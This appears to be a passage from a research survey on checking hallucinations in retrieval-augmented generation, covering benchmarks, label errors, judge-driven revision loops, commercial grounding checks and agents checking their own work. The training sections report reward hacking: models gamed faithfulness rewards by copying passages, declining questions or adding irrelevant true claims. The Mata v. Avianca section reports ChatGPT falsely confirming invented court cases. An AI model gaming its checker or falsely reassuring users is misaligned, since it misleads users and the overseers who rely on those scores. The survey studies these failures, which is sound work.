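| VeriHarness without the written guidance | 53.8 |
| VeriHarness with resolver and challenger sharing one context | 55.3 |
| Full VeriHarness | 56.1 |

Access to the evidence and a chance to revise account for more than half of the 6.5-point gain. Separating the two investigations, so that the investigators couldn't see each other's work, added only 0.8 points. They could still see the answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how much hiding the answers would have added. It does show that a model can correct some of its own errors with the answers in view if it has to go back to the sources.

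The challenger never rejected a point that all ten attempts got right, but it approved some shared errors. In about 70% of those cases, it checked a correct intermediate result and missed a mistake in a later step. An isolated checker would also miss such mistakes if its questions covered only the intermediate result.

VeriHarness is too expensive for an ordinary RAG assistant. With Opus, choosing the best of ten attempts cost $3.92 per task, and correcting it brought the total to about three times that. Generating the ten attempts is an additional cost. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts with two models, or roughly $40 for every ten.

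The model also wrote its own guidance after seeing which development tasks it had failed. In separate runs on two sets of tasks, it wrote the same rule both times, that a recalculation matching the earlier attempts doesn't confirm them. MARCH's reward treats such a match as proof that the answer is right.

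## Accuracy measured against human labels

Two readings of a passage can agree and both be wrong, so researchers also test checkers on answers that people have already labelled. Nearly every checker in these tests reads the claim or the whole answer before deciding, so an operator can learn much more from the results about ordinary judges than about isolated checking.

### How the test sets were made

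RAGTruth, one of the most popular human-labelled datasets, starts from 2,965 prompts with source material attached. The tasks are answering everyday questions from web passages, summarising, and describing structured data in prose. Six models released in 2023 produced a total of 17,790 responses, according to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025). People marked the hallucinations in these responses word by word. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that on the question-answering task, GPT-4 hallucinated in 4.4% of its answers and Llama 2 7B in 51.2%.

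LLM-AggreFact pools individual claims from 11 human-labelled collections, including RAGTruth. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, count 29,320 test claims, 16,371 of them from RAGTruth. The public leaderboard averages the 11 collections' balanced accuracy scores, so RAGTruth has the same weight as WiCE, a set of 358 claims from Wikipedia.

FaithBench (2025) is a deliberately hard benchmark made up of summaries on which existing detectors had disagreed. Ten modern models wrote the summaries, and experts labeled them. The best detectors then available were right only about half the time.

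In ContextualJudgeBench, a judge picks the better answer in each of 2,000 pairs, which include both natural and planted errors. In 2025 the best judge, OpenAI's o1, was right in both orders of presentation for about 55% of pairs. The much smaller MARCH-trained model later reached about 52%.

FACTS Grounding uses judges to score generators, so a high score is not evidence that a judge is accurate. The graded responses aren't public, so outsiders can't test other checkers on them. Google DeepMind (2025) released a successor in December, a suite of four benchmarks with 3,513 public examples and a private set held by Kaggle.

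### Scores in late 2026

On 15 November 2026, the top published system on LLM-AggreFact was Nimble-v4-max, with a balanced accuracy of 0.795. It and the next four systems, one of them from Perplexity, are all decision models, and their scores are within a point of each other. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson sell, also scored 0.795. It splits a claim into parts, asks models from three developers closed questions, and counts evidence against the claim only when two of them agree.

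Hobbs and Hinson also tested the three models alone. They do not name the models, but two are decision models and the third is a general-purpose frontier model. The table covers a sample of 2,992 claims, and its error rates are averages over the 11 collections.

| Checker | False acceptance rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 22.5% | 17.5% | 0.800 |
| Frontier model | 20.5% | 20.3% | 0.796 |
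| Decision model A | 32.2% | 10.5% | 0.787 |
| Decision model B | 33.4% | 11.0% | 0.778 |

Even the strictest of these accepts one in five unsupported claims. The gap between GauntletScore and the frontier model could be due to chance. The frontier model and the decision models differ greatly in how many unsupported claims they accept, but this difference barely shows in balanced accuracy.

The average also covers very different material. Nimble-v4-max scores 0.905 on RAGTruth and 0.604 on ExpertQA, where none of the leading systems scores much above 0.60. On news summaries, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims and decision model A caught 21. Each claim was a whole summary of several sentences, usually with one wrong detail, and much of GauntletScore's gain came from checking the summaries one sentence at a time.

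Judging a whole RAG response is harder than judging one claim. Liu and colleagues published error rates for GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's decision model on RAGTruth responses, and each model's rates give a balanced accuracy of 0.83. All these judges could see the source. Kumar and colleagues found that judges do little better than chance without it.

Long inputs reduce accuracy most in small checkers. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) had models choose between two responses to a long text. Kev-4B, a small decision model, matched the large generative judges at about 4,000 tokens, with 78% accuracy, but fell by about 20 percentage points at 8,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% at every length.

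### Planted errors are easier

The errors in RAGTruth and FaithBench are natural, meaning a model made them while trying to do the task. HaluEval, another common test set, consists largely of planted errors, which its makers produced by prompting ChatGPT to write plausible wrong answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and the trained detector was Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on labelled examples from each set. The paper's own test set, TRIVIA+, has passages of up to 94,000 characters. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall.

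| Test set | Errors | Judge | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | Planted | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth questions | Natural | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.694 | 0.663 |

A near-perfect score on HaluEval mostly means that the detector has learned to recognise how ChatGPT writes when told to be wrong. One giveaway, reported by Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, is that ChatGPT's wrong answers share more words with the passage than the correct answers do. A program that only measured this overlap, and treated more of it as a sign of error, reached an AUROC of 0.817 on the questions, compared with 0.795 for an entailment model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would give 0.5. In a real RAG system, the overlap program would penalise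 a generator for sticking to its sources.

Which checker ranks higher can also depend on the metric. On the RAGTruth questions, the judge found 86% of the hallucinated answers and the trained detector found 70%. Their false alarm rates, calculated from the published precision and accuracy, were about 20% and 9%. The judge therefore has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.83 against 0.81, although the detector has the higher F1.

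### Entailment models

Faujdar and Kadvani tested how well hallucinations can be detected on an ordinary laptop. Their best method combined a 184-million-parameter entailment model with a measure of semantic similarity. It reached an AUROC of 0.873 on HaluEval's questions, 0.749 on its dialogues and 0.574 on its summaries.

Much of the last figure reflects the set-up rather than the ability of small models. The program read only the first 800 characters of each document, and the median document had 3,458. When Faujdar and Kadvani cut the documents into chunks and compared each sentence of the summary with every chunk, the entailment model alone improved from 0.567 to 0.683. This took about twenty times as many model calls.

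*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) reports that an entailment model working on single sentences tracked the amount of planted error more closely than judges did. The ranking seems to reverse on natural errors. The entailment model that Kumar and colleagues ran on LLM-AggreFact did far worse than their judges.

### Reading the generator's activations

A monitor can also use the generator's activations instead of the text. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) averages the activations over the most important words of an answer, converts the retrieved passages into a vector of the same length, and measures the distance between the two, giving extra weight to directions in which they rarely differ. It flags an answer when this distance exceeds a threshold, and two hundred labelled examples are enough to set that threshold.

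On medical questions answered by Llama 3 8B, LatentAudit's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.948 for GPT-4o as a judge. LatentAudit took under a millisecond and GPT-4o about five seconds. But the experimenters planted these errors too, by swapping the passages for contradictory ones, which probably puts more distance between answer and evidence than a natural slip would. LatentAudit was less accurate when the passages were on topic but supported only part of the answer. On multi-step questions, its AUROC for telling those cases from faithful answers fell as low as 0.82. An answer that takes $8.4 million from the wrong column might be even harder to detect, because the figure does appear in the passage.

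*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on new responses to RAGTruth prompts, with errors that occurred naturally. Some detectors use activations, some use the probabilities that the generator assigned to its own words, and some use only the text. The table gives their AUROC for four generators.

| Detectors | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
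| Best that reads activations | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Average that reads activations | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Best of the others | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Methods that use a generator's activations can score higher, but they don't always. PRISM, the best method for Llama 3.1 8B at 0.80, scored only 0.60 on Qwen3 8B. An operator would have to test such a method on the particular generator, and can't use one if the generator is available only through a company's interface. The labels are also a weakness, because they came from GPT-4o-mini. A detector trained on them learns GPT-4o-mini's mistakes too, and repeating those mistakes raises its score.

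### When the label is wrong

People find it hard to spot hallucinations. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators for TRIVIA+ over two rounds, but a single annotator was still right only about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected up to six votes per sentence.

RAGTruth's annotators missed many hallucinations. For the later RAGTruth++, two people independently re-examined 408 RAGTruth responses, and the number of passages marked as hallucinated rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues, who built RT4CHART, then relabelled the whole RAGTruth test split to create RAGTruth-Enhance. They found hallucinations in 676 responses that originally had none marked. In one, the source said 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the response said "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another, the response changed a plaintiff's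 name from Joe Doe to John Doe, presumably because the model had seen "John Doe" far more often.

A judge that flagged either response would have been marked wrong under the original labels. GPT-6 Sol flagged about 500 of the 1,732 responses that RAGTruth lists as clean. If many of those are among the 676, its measured false alarm rate would be too high, because it would include correct flags on mislabeled responses.

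The new labels are biased too, because two of the researchers reviewed only the 1,546 responses where a language model's verdict differed from the original label. Any error that both the first annotators and the model missed is still unmarked, and a language-model judge is likely to miss it as well. The researchers also inspected 70 of the other responses and found over 98% correctly labelled, which means one mistake at most, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of several per cent.

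Labels made entirely by a model are worse. Chen and colleagues scored detectors on TRIVIA+ against human labels and then against labels from a model judge, which were only 74.9% accurate. A second judge, given a few worked examples, had an F1 of 0.692 against the human labels and 0.929 against the first judge's labels. The two judges made the same mistakes, and the scoring counted each shared mistake as correct.

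Some test items have no clear answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that judges given a basic prompt were 96.6% accurate overall but 61.8% accurate on ambiguous items. By the published counts, those items made up about 8% of the test and 88% of the errors. Seo and colleagues had already removed ambiguous and mislabelled items from LLM-AggreFact, and *FaithLens* (2025) uses their cleaned version. Scores on the cleaned version aren't comparable with those on the leaderboard.

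### RT4CHART on the new labels

RT4CHART is the claim-by-claim procedure from the free-trial example. Yu and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o mini, a cheap 2024 model, for about one cent per response. They compared it with Vectara's commercial detector, SelfCheckGPT, and LettuceDetect, a small model trained to mark suspicious words.

| Checker | RAGTruth++: errors found | RAGTruth++: F1 | RAGTruth-Enhance: errors found | RAGTruth-Enhance: F1 |
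|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 72% | 0.776 | 92% | 0.845 |
| Vectara | 27% | 0.424 | 61% | 0.724 |
| LettuceDetect | 23% | 0.371 | 55% | 0.681 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 14% | 0.244 | 17% | 0.286 |

"Errors found" is the share of hallucinated responses that the checker flagged. RT4CHART leads by a wide margin, but its claim-by-claim checking explains only part of the lead. On RAGTruth++, a single prompt asking GPT-4o mini to find the hallucinations directly had an F1 of 0.727. Checking each claim separately raised F1 by 0.049 and was far better than the single prompt at locating the wrong words.

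When most responses are hallucinated, F1 is also misleadingly high for a checker that flags too many. Yu and colleagues report 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses as the original labels did, which would be about 59% of RAGTruth-Enhance. A program that flagged every response would then have an F1 of 0.74, higher than that of Vectara's detector. By the same rough calculation, RT4CHART's false alarm rate is about 37% and Vectara's is about 10%. Their balanced accuracies are close, at 0.77 and 0.75. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger model, raised the share of errors found to 99%, but only by flagging roughly nine responses in ten.

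Of the methods tested, SelfCheckGPT is the closest to an isolated checker. In this version, a model answered the same question ten times from the same passages, without seeing the original answer, and then judged whether each new answer supported the original. This version missed more than four in five hallucinated responses. When Chen and colleagues used a more sensitive threshold on RAGTruth's questions, about four in five flags were wrong. On TRIVIA+, the method nearly matched the judge, with an F1 of 0.675.

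Comparing whole answers is probably the weak point. Two sound answers to an open question can mention different facts, and one wrong detail is easy to miss among many that agree. MARCH and Chain-of-Verification check one fact at a time, which avoids much of this problem, so SelfCheckGPT's results are only weak evidence against them.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose 5% of a system's claims are unsupported, or 50 out of 1,000, and its checker flags 80% of the unsupported claims and 20% of the supported ones. These flagging rates are close to the frontier model's on LLM-AggreFact.

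| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 flags are right, or about 17%. Of the 770 claims that pass, 10 are unsupported, or about 1.3%. The checker has cut the share of unsupported claims among those that get through by roughly three quarters, and a person who reviews the flags will find that five in six are false alarms. In general, if u is the share of unsupported claims, c the share of them that the checker catches and f its false alarm rate, then

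share of flags that are right = u·c / (u·c + (1 − u)·f)

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how often the generator makes unsupported claims. With the same checker, 4% of flags are correct if 1% of claims are unsupported, and 50% are correct if 20% of claims are unsupported. Switching to a better generator therefore makes the flags less reliable. The drop may be steeper than the formula predicts, because stronger models' errors are also harder to catch.

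The share of claims flagged is a poor estimate of the hallucination rate for the same reason. In this example it is 23%, when the true rate is 5%. An operator who knows c and f can correct for this:

u = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

Here that is (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 0.05. When errors are rare, a small mistake in the estimated false alarm rate can change the corrected figure a lot. If the false alarm rate were really 22%, the same 23% would imply that under 2% of claims were unsupported.

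In RAGTruth's part of LLM-AggreFact, 7.8% of the claims are labelled unsupported. The counts below come from Hobbs and Hinson's published rates.

| | GauntletScore | Decision model B |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.878 | 0.879 |
| Unsupported claims caught, of 1,269 | 1,152 | 1,057 |
| Sound claims flagged, of 15,102 | 2,280 | 1,133 |
| Share of flags that are right | 34% | 48% |
| Unsupported share of passed claims | 0.9% | 1.5% |

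The two checkers have the same balanced accuracy, but one lets through 117 unsupported claims instead of 212 and raises twice as many false alarms. A hospital might accept that tradeoff, though a shop's help desk probably wouldn't. Since RAGTruth's labels miss many errors, some of the apparent false alarms must be correct, and both checkers' flags are probably more reliable than the table suggests.

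### What an average hides

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a judge called all 105 responses it checked faithful. The responses came from recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers themselves labeled 102 faithful and three inaccurate, so the judge's accuracy was 97% and its false acceptance rate was 100%.

Reporting the two error rates separately would expose that judge, but it wouldn't reveal shared errors. Suppose a second checker with the same error rates also reviews the 1,000 claims above, and a flag from either checker stops a claim. Only 2 unsupported claims get through if the checkers' misses are independent, but all 10 get through if they miss the same claims. Their published scores are identical in both cases. GauntletScore's records include some shared misses. Its two decision models, from different developers,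 both classified 5,911 claims as supported with high confidence, so the system didn't send those claims to the frontier model. According to the human labels, 74 of them were unsupported.

The average can also hide which models' errors a checker misses. LLM-AggreFact mixes text from many generators, most of them old, so a checker could do well on it and still miss most of the errors made by the one model an operator uses.

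A user should ask for the false acceptance rate and the false alarm rate, how many items each is based on, and whether they apply to claims or to whole answers. The errors should have occurred naturally in output from the generator in use, or a very similar one, in documents of realistic length. The user should also ask who made the labels, and whether a language model chose which labels people reviewed. If the system has two checkers, the most important figure is the number of unsupported claims that both passed.

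Few suppliers will have all this for a customer's own documents. To measure a false acceptance rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points, an operator needs roughly 250 unsupported claims. If 5% of claims are unsupported, people have to label about 5,000 claims to find that many.

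## Checkers in use: revision loops, training rewards and products

Tests against human labels score a checker's verdict but don't change the answer. In use, a system acts on the verdict by sending the answer back for revision, rewarding the generator during training, or blocking the answer before a customer sees it. A wrong verdict can then damage a sound answer.

### Revising on a judge's advice

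Kumar and colleagues measured this damage by letting models revise their own work. Two small open models wrote 1,080 responses to prompts that contained 1,664 requirements a program could check, such as a word limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash criticised each response, the model that wrote it revised it, and the program checked the requirements again. Kumar and colleagues ran the same loop on factual questions and school arithmetic, scoring the revisions against the published answers. The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct.

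| Feedback given | Instruction following | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge with the relevant material hidden | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Judge with the relevant material in view | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Correct report from the scoring program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, the judge couldn't see the prompt, so it didn't know the requirements. With its advice, the models met 90 requirements they had previously missed, about as many as the 98 when they were simply asked to revise. But they also broke 331 requirements they had already met, compared with 56 without the advice. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the other 146 were side effects of edits aimed at something else.

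Most deployed judges see more than the responses alone. In a follow-up on 300 responses, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge the user's request but removed the requirements, as if an operator had put them in separate instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points, while a bare request to revise raised it by 6. When the judge again saw only the responses, the share fell with each of three rounds, from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68%.

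The factual questions are closest to RAG, because the judge saw the question and answer but not the source text. Revising on the judge's advice lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and a bare request to revise lowered it by nearly as much. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, accuracy fell 7 points when the source was hidden and rose 16 when it was shown. Showing the source to the other judge did not bring a large benefit. Haiku's advice with the source even led to higher accuracy than the scoring program's report, which indicated that the answer was wrong but not why.

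Asking for a revision without giving a reason did the most harm in arithmetic, where the model turned 69 of its 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can benefit from rereading an instruction but has nothing new to consult after finishing a sum. A RAG generator can reread its passages if the operator supplies them again.

A revision loop reduces errors only if it fixes more than it introduces. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, a checker correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 190. If the generator repairs half of the 40, the loop removes 20 errors. It adds more errors than it removes if the generator also spoils more than 20 of the 190 sound claims, or about one in nine. Jin and colleagues' five-round loop on medical images lowered average accuracy even though the judge could see the evidence.

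An operator can reduce the risk by acting on fewer complaints. When Kumar and colleagues forwarded only the uninformed judge's most serious complaint, the loss shrank from 10 points to 4.

### Training a model to please its checker

Training gives a model many more chances to exploit a checker's weaknesses. MARCH's answers led to fewer checking questions as training went on, and models trained with other factuality rewards have learned similar shortcuts.

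Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to write RAG answers and used the share of supported sentences as the reward. A sentence copied from the passages is almost always supported. If s_c is the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, s_a the share it accepts among sentences the model wrote itself, and ρ the share of sentences that are copied, the average reward is

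R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Suppose the checker accepts 99% of copied sentences and 90% of those the model writes itself. If the model then raises the share of copied sentences from 40% to 70%, its reward rises from 93.6% to 96.3%, even though it has become no better at writing supported sentences.

The table shows the results when Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B on open questions. Exact match is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response.

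| Training | Reward | Words copied | Average length | Questions declined | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 39% | 74 words | 6% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9 | 73% | 14 words | 0% | 27.6% |
| Same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39% | 60 words | 15% | 41.8% |
| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 12% | 37 words | 65% | 20.2% |

The checker wasn't wrong to accept the copied sentences, because a copied sentence is normally faithful. The reward failed because it measured only faithfulness, so the model could increase it by giving less information. When copying was penalised, the model instead declined most questions or wrote sentences such as "The song was released", which repeat what the question already implies.

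Pham and colleagues' remedy gives credit only to sentences that the passages support, that the model wrote itself rather than copied, and that add information beyond the question. Standard training raises or lowers the probability of a whole answer, so good sentences in an answer also make a copied one more likely. The new method instead compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question.

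This cut the share of unsupported sentences among those the models wrote themselves by a median of 38% across four models and five question sets. The models also wrote more supported sentences of their own. But they declined to answer less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer.

Human annotators confirmed the improvement for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, but found it was smaller than the automated judge had measured. They judged 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the trained model's, a reduction of about a quarter. On the same collection of questions, the automated judge's figure for this model fell by more than a third, from 27.9% to 17.4%. The two measurements may cover different sentences, but the difference is a reason to have people check such gains.

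### Facts that don't answer the question

Models can also score well with an automated fact-checker by making true statements that are beside the point. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer from memory, using as the reward VeriScore, a checker that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for support for each one. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

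The next table shows the effect of different rewards. The last column is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share of claims supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
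| Share supported and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model trained with the second reward scored highest on VeriScore, but GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. Adding a second judge for relevance and general quality kept most of the measured gain in accuracy and made the answers more useful. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check the results, so the evidence that accuracy had improved came from VeriScore, which also supplied the reward. They did run VeriScore on different underlying models for training and evaluation.

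In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently tried to reproduce this method and four others. They trained the same base model with each method and compared the results on four shared tests. No method clearly improved on the base model. The only two significant gains were a small one on biographies and an artefact of one model having learned to answer in a sentence or less.

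Amatya and colleagues used about a tenth of the published training for the VeriScore method, so their result doesn't refute the original one. They did confirm that the method's reward rises as an answer gains true but irrelevant claims, which means a model could game it by adding them. Their short training run doesn't show that the model learned to do this, since 36% of its biographies contained such claims, by their counts about the lowest rate among the methods that wrote full answers.

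Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried a simpler reward. An answer earned 1 if a judge found nothing in it that contradicted retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise, so padding an answer with safe claims earned no partial credit. The measured hallucination rate in long answers fell by 39.3%, and the answers contained nearly as many correct claims as before. The model's score on a general helpfulness test fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a model trained on a graded VeriScore reward.

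Part of that difference may come from when training stopped. Training was supposed to stop once the score on any test of general ability had dropped by more than 10%, but the graded-reward model evidently passed that limit. An all-or-nothing reward isn't a complete defence, since MARCH uses one. This version also looks only for contradictions, so an unsupported statement gets the full reward if no page contradicts it, and a RAG operator would need a stricter rule.

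### What commercial checks receive and return

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell grounding checks that an operator can add to a RAG system. The table is based on their documentation: Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* and AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*.

| | Google Cloud | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
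| Receives the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Receives the source text | Up to 200 passages | Yes | Up to 100,000 characters |
| Receives the question | No | For question-answering tasks | Yes |
| Returns | Support score from 0 to 1, with citations and optional scores for each claim | Grounded or ungrounded, with optional explanation and correction | Separate scores for grounding and relevance |
| Published error rates | None | None | None |

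All three checks read the answer, so none is an isolated checker. The documentation reports no test of whether the answer sways them, and it gives no false acceptance rate, false alarm rate or measure of agreement with people.

Google's check treats each sentence as one claim and requires the passages to support all of it. In the documentation's example, the sources name Leonardo DiCaprio and Kate Winslet as the stars of *Titanic*, so the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" receives no citation, and the two-sentence answer containing it scores 0.54. The check also exempts some sentences, such as "Here is what I found", from needing support. If it exempted a factual sentence by mistake, that sentence would go unchecked.

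Google's check doesn't receive the question, so it can't assess whether a supported answer is the one the user wanted. Suppose a user asks in 2026 for that year's revenue and the generator replies, "Revenue was $8.4 million in 2024." If the passages give that figure for 2024, the answer should get a high support score. Amazon's check should detect the mismatch through its relevance score.

Operators using Amazon's check set a minimum for each score. If the minimum is 0.7, the system treats any answer that scores lower as a hallucination and can replace it with a standard message. The default version of the check lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. A newer version penalizes these less. The same answer can score differently in the two versions, and AWS advises customers to test their minimum scores on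 their own data before switching.

BigDATAwire's *Amazon Expands Guardrails Feature for Bedrock* (2024) reports Amazon's claim that its Bedrock Guardrails check can detect and filter more than 75% of hallucinations. An operator can't judge that number without knowing the false alarm rate.

Microsoft is more open about what kind of model it uses. In a March 2024 post, it wrote that some developers had asked a language model whether an answer was grounded, and that this had missed too many unsupported claims. Microsoft therefore built an entailment model for the task. Turning on the optional explanations of verdicts brings a general-purpose language model back into the check, because that mode needs a GPT model that the customer sets up, according to Microsoft's *Quickstart*.

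Microsoft's correction feature, still in preview, also rewrites the answer. If the source dates the Battle of Hastings to 1066 and the answer gives 1065, the feature returns a corrected sentence. This is a revision loop with a single round. The documentation doesn't mention checking the new text or give figures for how often a correction makes a correct sentence wrong. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that this error rate is the key figure.

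### How laboratories grade hallucination

AI laboratories use similar graders to measure their own models. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a language-model grader with web access that looked for factual errors in answers to realistic ChatGPT prompts. Human reviewers independently assessed the claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the reviewers did.

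The grader may well have been the better of the two, since RAGTruth's annotators also missed many errors. But the grader's reasons could anchor an inspector who reads them before deciding who was right. The test also checked answers for truth against the web, so it gives little evidence of whether the grader could tell if an answer agreed with a particular set of passages.

Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore, a comparable checker. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84%, so a grader that agrees with people 75% of the time isn't necessarily poor. However, where the two researchers agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct but only 65% of its rejections were. A laboratory that used it to count errors would therefore overstate how often its model hallucinates.

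The choice of evidence had an even larger effect. The share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points when Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. A published hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the laboratory also reports what its grader searched.

### Failures in use

The best-known example of a language model confirming its own fabrications comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury suit against an airline. In 2023 a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited non-existent court decisions. According to the court's opinion, one of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, got the decisions from ChatGPT. He asked it whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that it appeared in legal databases. When he asked whether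 the others were fake, it replied that they were real too.

ChatGPT had no retrieved passages to read, so this wasn't a failure of RAG. It checked its answers from the same memory that had produced them, with the invented cases still in the conversation. Its reply could have come from anchoring, a repeated error or a habit of reassuring users, and we can't tell which from the transcript. Outside evidence exposed the inventions when the airline's lawyers looked for the decisions and couldn't find them.

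DataRobot's *Judging judges*, an undated report by a company that sells AI software, describes a failure closer to RAG. The company's systems sometimes failed to retrieve the information a question needed and replied that it wasn't available. A judge then compared each reply with a reference answer. In one case, the reference named the cousins in a family tree, but the judge accepted the reply that there was too little information to name them. DataRobot says such mistakes skewed its results by 10% to 20%.

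DataRobot blames the replies' confident tone but didn't test its effect separately. It built a set of 807 judgments labelled by people and used it to choose better judges. The best agreed with the labels about 96% of the time. A detailed prompt helped, but the majority vote of three or five models was no more accurate than a single model.

Reports like these prove that a failure can happen and sometimes show how, but they can't show how often. Successful checks don't lead to court cases, errors that a checker passes may never be discovered, and the failures that do get reported tend to be those that embarrassed someone. The reports also lack a comparison, so nobody knows whether ChatGPT would have said the cases were fake in a fresh conversation, or whether DataRobot's judge would have rejected the same reply in plainer words.

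### Agents that test their own work

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, avoided some of these problems by examining every attempt that ten agents made at a fixed set of tasks. The agents worked by typing commands into a computer. In each attempt, language models identified when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then recreated that solution, ran the benchmark's official tests on it, and compared the result with the agent's own check.

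The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. They detected 61% of their wrong solutions and passed 90% of their correct ones. When they reported an error, they were right 93% of the time, but only 52% of the solutions they passed were correct.

The 52% depends heavily on how often the first attempt was wrong. The published averages imply that only about 31% of the first solutions were correct. If a RAG checker had the same error rates and 95% of the claims it read were sound, about 98% of the claims it passed would be sound. The agents had many more errors to catch than such a checker would, but their checks weren't unusually poor.

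The agents repaired only 49% of the wrong solutions they had detected, but the work they did after the first complete solution still raised their success rate by an average of 25 points. They could run programs and inspect the results, so their checks could produce new evidence, which a RAG judge can't do by rereading the same passages.

The repair rate ranged from 24% to 76% across agents and had a correlation of 0.98 with their final success. Luo and colleagues therefore trained weaker models on examples in which the weaker model finished a first solution, right or wrong, and a stronger model then checked it and repaired any errors it found. This raised success rates by 10 to 17 points. Training on the stronger model's complete solutions helped less, probably because its mistakes weren't the ones the weaker model would have to find.
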